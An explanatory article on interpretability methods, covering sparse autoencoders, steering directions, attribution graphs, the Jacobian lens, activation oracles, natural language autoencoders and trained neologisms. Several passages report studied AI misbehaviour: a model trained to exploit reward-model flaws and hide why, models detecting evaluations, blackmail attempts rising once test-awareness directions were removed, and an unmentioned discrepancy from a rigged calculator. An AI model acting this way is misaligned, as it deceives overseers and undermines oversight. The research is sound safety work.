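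The negative results are strong evidence against treating a dictionary as a complete inventory of a model's concepts. They provide less evidence about its value as a source of hypotheses, and Marks describes SAEs as a kind of "fancy clustering" loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that some future form of SAE might do better, but distinguishes this hope from any claim about current SAEs.

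### Directions for concepts chosen in advance

The probe that beat the SAE had the advantage of labels showing which requests were harmful. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five ways to find a direction from labelled examples. The simplest is to take the difference between two averages, as in the slider for bold fonts. In the invented network, the difference between the average animal and the average food, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71, 0), the same as entry 1 of the dictionary.

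The recursive feature machine, the most elaborate of the five, first learns to predict the label from the activation. It then calculates how quickly the prediction changes with each number in the activation, which gives a list of rates, *g*, for each example. The method multiplies every pair of entries in *g* and averages each product over all the examples to get a square table of numbers. It uses the table's main direction, along which the prediction is most sensitive overall, as the concept's direction.

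In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues used recursive feature machines to find directions for concepts. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, they found directions for 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. Weakening the direction for refusal made a model give instructions for using cocaine. The paper also reports that detectors built on these directions identified false or toxic content more accurately than models that judged the text directly.

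These are better practical results than SAEs have achieved on comparable tasks, but people supplied all 512 concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) draws the same contrast for chess programs, where a probe needs positions that someone has already labelled. In the invented network, examples labelled "animal" and "food" can be used to find entry 1 but not entry 3, because nobody has a name for what "rabbit" and "carrot" share in entry 3. To find it this way, someone would first have to group those two words together, so they would already have noticed the distinction.

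### Linking features into an explanation

A list of features does not show which ones affected the answer. An attribution graph tries to show this for one output on one prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in 2025:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to imitate the calculations in some of the model's layers.
2. Run the prompt through the model. Keep fixed the pattern by which information moves between tokens, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's imitation is inaccurate.
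3. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one adds to the later one. This is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a weight for the connection.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Read what remains, group related features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph links features for "Dallas" to a group named "Texas", and features for "capital" to a group that makes the model name a capital. Both groups increase the score of "Austin". A weaker connection links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine reasoning with something closer to simple association. The experiment described earlier, which replaced Texas with California, tested this graph.

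The last step takes most of the expert's time. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours, so one person could analyse perhaps two or three a day. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method keeps the movement of information between tokens fixed, it cannot explain why the model moved information from one token and not another. Another participant in the discussion with Marks praised researchers in this line of work for accepting that people may have to adjust the features by hand, instead of assuming that the dictionary contains the model's true ones.

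### The nearest familiar name

The names in an attribution graph, like all feature labels, come from people or from models trained on human writing. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), for example, applies an SAE to CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space, and names each feature after the closest match in a large vocabulary. This method gives every feature a name, even if the feature captures a distinction that no word expresses.

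A language model that writes labels has more freedom because it can combine words into a long description. But it still has to summarise a few passages briefly, and it will tend to use a phrase that readers recognise. For entry 4 in the invented network, which is active for "mouse" and "cheese", it might write "things found in a mousetrap". That label correctly predicts whether the entry is active for each of the four words, but it could still be wrong about many others.

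One commenter on the DeepMind results imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful intent", which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. A labeller would call the feature "harmful intent", and the label would probably score very well. But a test that uses randomly chosen inactive passages will contain few of the cases where the two concepts differ. The commenter suggested judging such a feature by how well it predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of by how well it matches a human category.

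A researcher looking for machine-only concepts could therefore start with a label's errors, collecting passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and passages that activate it but don't fit. If the errors follow a pattern, the feature may need a new word or a better description. A low score alone doesn't show that a feature is a machine-only concept, because the feature could be a meaningless mixture or a product of absorption. The researcher would also have to change the feature's activation and check that the model's behaviour changes as the new description predicts.

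Bricken and colleagues did part of this with their three base64 features. The feature for encoded text was puzzling at first because it responded to some strings of letters and digits but not to others that looked similar. They worked out the difference by decoding the strings. If a labeller had written "base64" for all three features, each label would have been correct, but nobody would have known to look for a difference.

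## Translating activations into sentences

A label describes one feature, so someone reading an activation with a hundred active features still has to work out how they fit together. Researchers have therefore tried to use language models to describe whole activations. The simplest methods produce a ranked list of words, and more elaborate ones produce several paragraphs.

### Words that a model is close to saying

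At its last layer, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the activation with that token's vector. The highest-scoring tokens are the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same vectors to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The top-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of that activation.

The logit lens assumes that the earlier layer and the last layer use the same coordinates. Suppose the later layers of the invented network swap the first two numbers of every activation, and the last layer scores "animal" with the vector (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and "food" with (0.8, −0.6, 0). The earlier activation for "rabbit" is (2, −1, 1), so the logit lens scores "animal" at −2.2 and "food" at 2.2, wrongly ranking "food" higher. If we first swap the two numbers, as the later layers will, the activation becomes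 (−1, 2, 1) and "animal" scores 2.0.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate this missing step with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. This one shows how much each number in a last-layer activation changes when each number in an earlier activation rises slightly. They average the table over many texts and use it to calculate the scores:

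J = average of (∂h_final at position t′ ÷ ∂h at position t)

token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the earlier activation, W holds the token vectors, and norm rescales the list as the model does before its last step. The average covers 1,000 texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. In the invented network, J is the table that swaps the first two numbers.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up words the model might say later. Averaging over many texts also removes effects specific to one context. For example, in a question about legs, a representation of "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8", but over many texts it should raise the score of "spider" more consistently.

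Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

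The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and shows little except the next token in the last few. Even in the layers between, some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether these were noise or concepts with no single-token name. A concept that only the machine has could easily look like noise. The lens also lists words without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might describe a fact about spiders or a story about eight spiders.

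### How much of an activation the words cover

Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could probably rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding only a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

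The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. For vectors that represent a single concept, the median share was 6–7%. Yet this part had most of the influence on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped in the J-space part of another item's vector, that item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, did so in only 5%.

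They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the test would affect its reasoning rather than its speech. Even heavy suppression hardly affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step dropped almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems declined much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

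Narrower swaps show what the model can do without the J-space. With its "Spanish" component changed to "French", the model read a Spanish passage, said it was in French, and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the same language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

Line lengths gave a similar result. As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line along a curve in its activations. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. So a model can use information without being ready to state it, and can sometimes make it available when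 asked.

Variance measures how much activations differ and is a poor guide to how many concepts they contain, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of a model cannot be put into words. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe. Some of the rest may consist of machine-only concepts, but we cannot tell how much from this measurement.

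Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired it. The theory holds that people are conscious of information when it enters a "global workspace" shared by many brain processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but suggest that the figure of about 25 active words overstates the J-space's capacity, because several words can describe one thing. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once across the layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

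Dehaene and Naccache caution that a model's account of itself may be unreliable. Earlier research found that a language model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with the actual calculation. In a separate commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find the case for a global workspace inconclusive, partly because language models may not have distinct modules for it to connect. They remain very uncertain whether such models have experiences. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes it less likely that they are specific to Claude.

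### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in ordinary sentences. A word list, by contrast, gives the same kind of readout whatever the reader wants to know. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer. For example, they might tell a model at the start of a conversation to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation later, and train the oracle to predict from it what the model will discuss.

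People can train the oracle only on questions whose answers they can find out, so it has to generalise to the questions that interest them most. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers consider such errors harder to spot than those in unprompted descriptions, because the question suggests a plausible answer. If someone asks whether the model believes that the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" without any evidence in the activation.

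### Training a translator without correct answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses neither the questions nor the known answers. It has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into an English explanation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that explanation alone.

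A language model normally starts by converting each token into a vector. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program replaces that token's vector with a rescaled copy of the activation. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation. A final linear step converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

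Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same texts and writes short summaries of what a model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
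2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds each activation from them. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to make its errors smaller still. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

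Suppose that in the second stage the verbalizer tries describing the activation for "rabbit", (2, −1, 1), as "food", "animal" and "animal that eats carrots", and the reconstructor turns these descriptions into (−1.5, 1.5, 2), (1.5, −1.5, 2) and (2, −1, 1). The squared errors are 19.5, 1.5 and 0, with an average of 7. Training then makes "food", whose error is above average, less likely and the other two more likely, especially the last, without checking whether rabbits eat carrots.

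The warm start makes the explanations readable. In some early runs without one, the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. But the warm start also biases the NLA, because the verbalizer first learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is far above the J-space's 10%, so the explanations seem to convey much more than the words a model is ready to output. An independent researcher trained an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B and found that about 95% of the improvement during reinforcement learning came from outside the J-space.

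However, the comparison overstates how much the explanation tells a human reader, because the reconstructor is built from the same model and can fill in much that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation describes a text as a children's rhyme without mentioning grammar, the reconstructor may still be able to add the usual grammatical features. A person reading it would not learn about those features.

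### What the explanations have helped people find

The carrot couplet was the first test of whether an explanation describes something the model uses. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. In about half of attempts, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house", about equally often. A more direct test replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, and this did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, when applied at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

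Adding "mouse" to an activation might just make a model more likely to say "mouse", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment without naming the desired answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a note showing that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something about the reward, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

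NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. Their explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a message with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples.

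Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more controlled test on a version of Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had learned dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and had also learned to hide the reason for them. An AI auditor had to discover that reason. An auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

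Even with an NLA, the auditor failed in at least 85% of attempts. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model produced text about flaws in reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about only the individual habits. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to use could easily choose the wrong one. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that described the supposed flaws, it did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no benefit.

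Explanations can also suggest that a model suspects a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic reports signs of this in explanations for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. J-lens results from Sonnet 4.5 offer some independent support. In a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the readouts included words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180.

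### Hidden codes and false details

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, such as by encoding information in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each explanation, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but this also removed content.

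These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but much weaker evidence that the content is true. In the earlier example where the translator wrote "duke" for every animal, translating the text into French would turn "duke" into "duc", and a reconstructor that understood French could still recover the animal.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had another model, Haiku 4.5, compare the claims in explanations with the text that Opus 4.6 had read. Broad claims were right more often than specific ones. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Many of the errors were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

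Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for repeated themes and checking important conclusions with another method, such as an attribution graph.

They followed this advice when Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this by showing that an "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the problem.

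All of these accuracy figures are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. People most want to know about the model's plans or suspicions, but nobody has a comparable measure of how often claims about those are true. A verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer a likely plan from the text's subject even if the activation contains no such plan.

### An NLA that learned from false statements

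Another team used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much the explanations depend on the warm start. They gave one NLA the usual warm start. For the second NLA's warm start, they had Claude write statements that were related to each text but false. They then trained both NLAs with the same reinforcement learning and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims in their explanations of 1,000 new texts.

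| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" here if it is true of the text, so calling a recipe an article about dogs would be implausible. The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Just as worrying, reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate while raising its FVE.

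As with "duke" and "bishop", a systematic falsehood can help the reconstructor recover an activation as well as the truth can. So any pressure towards truth has to come from other parts of the training, mainly the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it.

The false explanations also contained some useful, accurate information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything up, and so did the NLA that learned from it. For a passage about exercise that broke off at "exer", both NLAs correctly gave the last token and mentioned exercise, but the second wrongly said the passage described a book. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score can therefore come from a small part of the explanation.

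Reinforcement learning removed some of what the verbalizer learned from its warm start. In another version, the team added the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed to every summary, and the sentence was gone within 100 steps. It took up space and was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor tell one from another. False statements that vary with the text can help, which may be why they survived.

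The experiment shows that an NLA can have a high FVE even when its claims are almost entirely false, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens in practice, since nobody would deliberately start a working NLA from falsehoods. The team also used a single small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the comparable NLA they released. Even the team's ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, whose rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Yet the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, so choosing the NLA with the higher FVE would have meant choosing the less truthful one.

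### Rewarding accuracy

An obvious fix is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. The independent researcher working with Qwen 3.6-27B found that the text did not support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations, but the reconstructor still got much of its information from these details. Replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style but keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072.

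The researcher then added a second score to the reward, equal to the share of an explanation's specific details that appear in the original text. If an explanation mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake appears in the text, it scores 0.5. After 800 more training steps, the average score had risen from 0.124 to 0.417, and the FVE from 0.413 to 0.419. In this case, making the explanations more accurate did not make reconstruction worse.

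The result comes from one model, and the score checks only for exact matches. The score could encourage the verbalizer to copy phrases from the text, which a person can read anyway, and might penalize the most useful discoveries. In the couplet, the model planned to use "rabbit" before the word appeared, so a checker that looked for it in the text would count it as an error. To reward true claims about plans, a checker would need to compare them with what the model did next or with the effect of changing the activation.

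Concepts that the model cannot put into words may be harder to recover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a secret trigger for bad behaviour, which other tools can detect but the model may be unable to describe. A concept that only machines have could pose a similar problem. The verbalizer learned to write from human text and Claude's summaries, so it would probably describe such a concept with the nearest familiar words unless someone gave it a new word.

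### Seventy-six hours of reading

Even accurate explanations take time to read. In the Qwen2.5-7B study, explanations were limited to 150 tokens, or about 110 words. One of that length takes about 27.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A transcript of 10,000 tokens has an activation at each position in the chosen layer, so reading all 10,000 explanations would take about 76 hours, compared with about half an hour for the transcript itself.

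The NLAs for Claude write up to about 500 tokens per activation. At that length, the same transcript would take about 255 hours to read. Generating that much text also takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript much longer than this one. The J-lens takes far less compute because it needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer. Its ten words are also much faster to read than a paragraph, but they leave out much more.

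Software can search or summarise the explanations, but people then rely on a second model to pick out what matters. They can instead read a sample, but a sample can miss a brief thought. To check whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a similar blackmail scenario, this method found suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, because the statements were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. Even the explanations of tokens right beside such a statement did not mention it.

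## New words for machine concepts

Explanations of activations take whole paragraphs partly because English may have no short name for what they describe. One remedy is a neologism, a new word that people can type and a language model can interpret. Hewitt and colleagues argue for neologisms in their position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*.

### The case against familiar names

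Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, as in Kim's two circles. To discuss a concept that only a machine has, people need a way to refer to it, even before they understand it.

People who coin words for machine concepts have to choose a level of detail. A full list of a network's calculations is exact but too specific to reuse. The statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is easy to remember but too broad to explain much of its play. Ordinary words have the same limits, since people stop using a word that applies to almost nothing, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Words between these extremes can last, whether they are fairly precise, like "doomscroll", or vaguer, like "vibe".

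Researchers are also prone to confirmation bias because they hope to find human-like concepts in networks. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the label is reasonable at first glance, but they would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

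Suppose researchers used "zib" instead of "found in a mousetrap" as the name for the feature that "mouse" and "cheese" share in the invented network. Someone who read that cheese is zib would have to find out what "zib" meant instead of thinking they already knew.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word works better than a long description in existing words, because a description is tiresome to repeat and hard to combine with other words. English speakers made "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would have been hard to do with a long description of a house.

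This reply shows that new words are convenient, but not that people need them to understand AI. A reader learns nothing from the word "zib" until someone supplies a description or a set of examples, and the reader's understanding then comes from those.

### Training one vector

Neologism training creates the vector that a model's first layer receives for a new word:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary. Give it the vector of an existing word, such as "ensure", as a starting point.
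2. Write requests that contain the new word. Pair each with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that does not.
3. Freeze the rest of the model, and adjust only the new vector to make the chosen answers more likely.

The vector has only a few thousand numbers, and the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the vector on written definitions instead of pairs of answers.

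For pairs, let g be the amount by which an answer's log probability has risen since training began. The loss that Hewitt and colleagues use is then

loss = −log σ(β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)]) − log σ(β × g(chosen))

Here σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is 0.2. At the start, both values of g are zero and the loss is 1.39. If g rises to 5 for the chosen answer and falls to −5 for the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.44. If g instead falls to −5 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one, the gap is the same but the loss rises to 1.44. In early experiments, both answers became less likely and the model's text broke down. The second term prevents this.

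### Length, variety and quality

Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words for Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The first replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". With "ensure", none of Gemma's answers to the test questions met the length limits, and one answer, a tiramisu recipe, was 344 words too short. With the new word, many more answers were the right length, although Gemma brought the recipe up to length partly by adding a troubleshooting section.

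The second word was a request for variety. To test it, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Without the word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. Using the word raised this chance substantially.

These two words convey human concepts to a machine. The third, "good", was meant to convey a machine's concept to humans, namely what Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5. For each instruction, the highest-scoring answer served as the chosen example in training and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After training, when prompts used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored its own answers 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2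 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones.

The difference shows that the new word affected the answers in the intended direction. But Hewitt and colleagues give no average for Gemma's ordinary answers, or for answers to a request that used the English word "good", so we can't tell whether the new word captured anything that "good" missed.

### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B, using answers that a stronger model had written to specification. They gave Gemma no definitions, then asked it for synonyms or a description of each word, which they call self-verbalization.

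Because a model can invent a meaning, they checked the replies with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Unlike the rebuilding score for NLAs, this tests an effect on behaviour.

The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers that a request closes:

gap closed = (score with the request − ordinary score) ÷ (training score − ordinary score)

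For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word brought Gemma's average down to 1.9, which closed 98% of the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
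| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, but a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write them. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. Each question also included a request such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", so Gemma's replies displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. Gemma described flattery answers as "almost robotic" and overly formal in one reply, but praised the user's brilliance in others. Gemini's instruction was to open with a warm compliment, which Gemini could have inferred from the praise alone.

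Gemma sometimes described a word correctly. For example, it described single-sentence answers as complete, self-contained sentences "expressed in exactly one sentence", although no one had given it that description.

A poor description can also get a high plug-in score. The researchers trained the word for wrong answers on factual errors and flawed reasoning, but its description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to include misspellings. The description scored 127% because following it also produces wrong answers. However, someone who read it would expect gibberish and might not watch for a plausible mistake.

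*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, says that nobody has yet established when self-verbalization works. Models can also be poor at predicting their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models had only a description of a situation, their predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04). More informative questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (0.35).

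### "Give me a lack answer"

Plug-in evaluation, which tests a synonym by using it in a prompt, began when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's list included "lack", which seemed wrong, but they tested it by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

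The word "lack" is called a machine-only synonym, an ordinary word that affects a model in a way people would not expect. Other machine-only synonyms had weaker effects. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers.

Odd wording alone probably doesn't explain the effect of "lack", because asking for a "record" answer didn't change the number of sentences. But Hewitt and colleagues didn't ask people what they would expect from a "lack answer", and some might guess that it would leave things out. Gemma's own explanation, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", didn't help.

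Some of the odd synonyms may come from the vector each new word started with. The word for frequent use of "like" began with the vector for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers began with the vector for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. A strange synonym is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is strange. Training each word from several starting points would show which synonyms belong to the concept.

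### Whether the words combine

"House" is more useful than a paragraph because people can combine it with other words, so new words should combine too. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained "~short" and "~kidmode", a word for child-friendly answers, in Mistral 7B. Alone, "~short" closed 95.5% of its gap and "~kidmode" 69.2%. When a request used both, the figures fell to 84.5% and 23.4%. Even alone, "~kidmode" did worse than a written instruction for child-friendly answers, which closed 85.7%.

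Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained new words for three concepts: short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. When asked for all three at once with the new words, Gemma met the length goal 39% of the time, the numbers goal 47% and the probability goal 67%. When the prompt instead contained five examples, the figures were 40%, 87% and 24%. Compared with the examples, the new words helped only with the probability concept. That concept is the closest of the three to a machine-only one, but Hewitt and colleagues do not report trying to have Gemma explain it.

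Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a new word for "and" as well. They first trained separate words for 15 requirements, such as writing in German or using 70 to 90 words, by matching each word's effect to that of a written instruction. They then froze those words and trained the "and" on pairs. The test below used combinations of three requirements that had not appeared in this training:

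| Request to Qwen3-8B | Answers meeting all three requirements |
|---|---|
| New words side by side | 33.2% |
| New words joined by the ordinary "and" | 47.1% |
| Written instructions | 54.0% |
| New words joined by the trained "and" | 59.5% |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 62.9% |

New words can combine, but a model does not automatically apply English grammar to them. The order of the requirements affected success more with the trained "and" than with written instructions. All 15 requirements already have ordinary names, so the experiment did not test whether a word for an unfamiliar concept would combine as well.

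### Moving a word to another model

The trained vector itself does not work in other models, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them. Radevski and colleagues had to train new words for each model they tested.

An ordinary word found through one model's self-verbalization can also work on another model. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a "lack answer", its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. This result covers only one word and two models from the same company, so it is weak evidence about machines in general.

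Examples may transfer a concept more reliably. Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples of a made-up word in the prompt, without training a vector. Across five concepts, this closed an average of 96% of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 46% for the much smaller Gemma.

### Words kept away from people

Some work from 2026 uses new words because people can't type them. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of harmful behaviour, together with an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The model then links the behaviour to the instruction and shows it less often when the instruction is absent. But a user could trigger the behaviour by typing the instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the instruction with a trained new word, then deletes the word's vectors before release.

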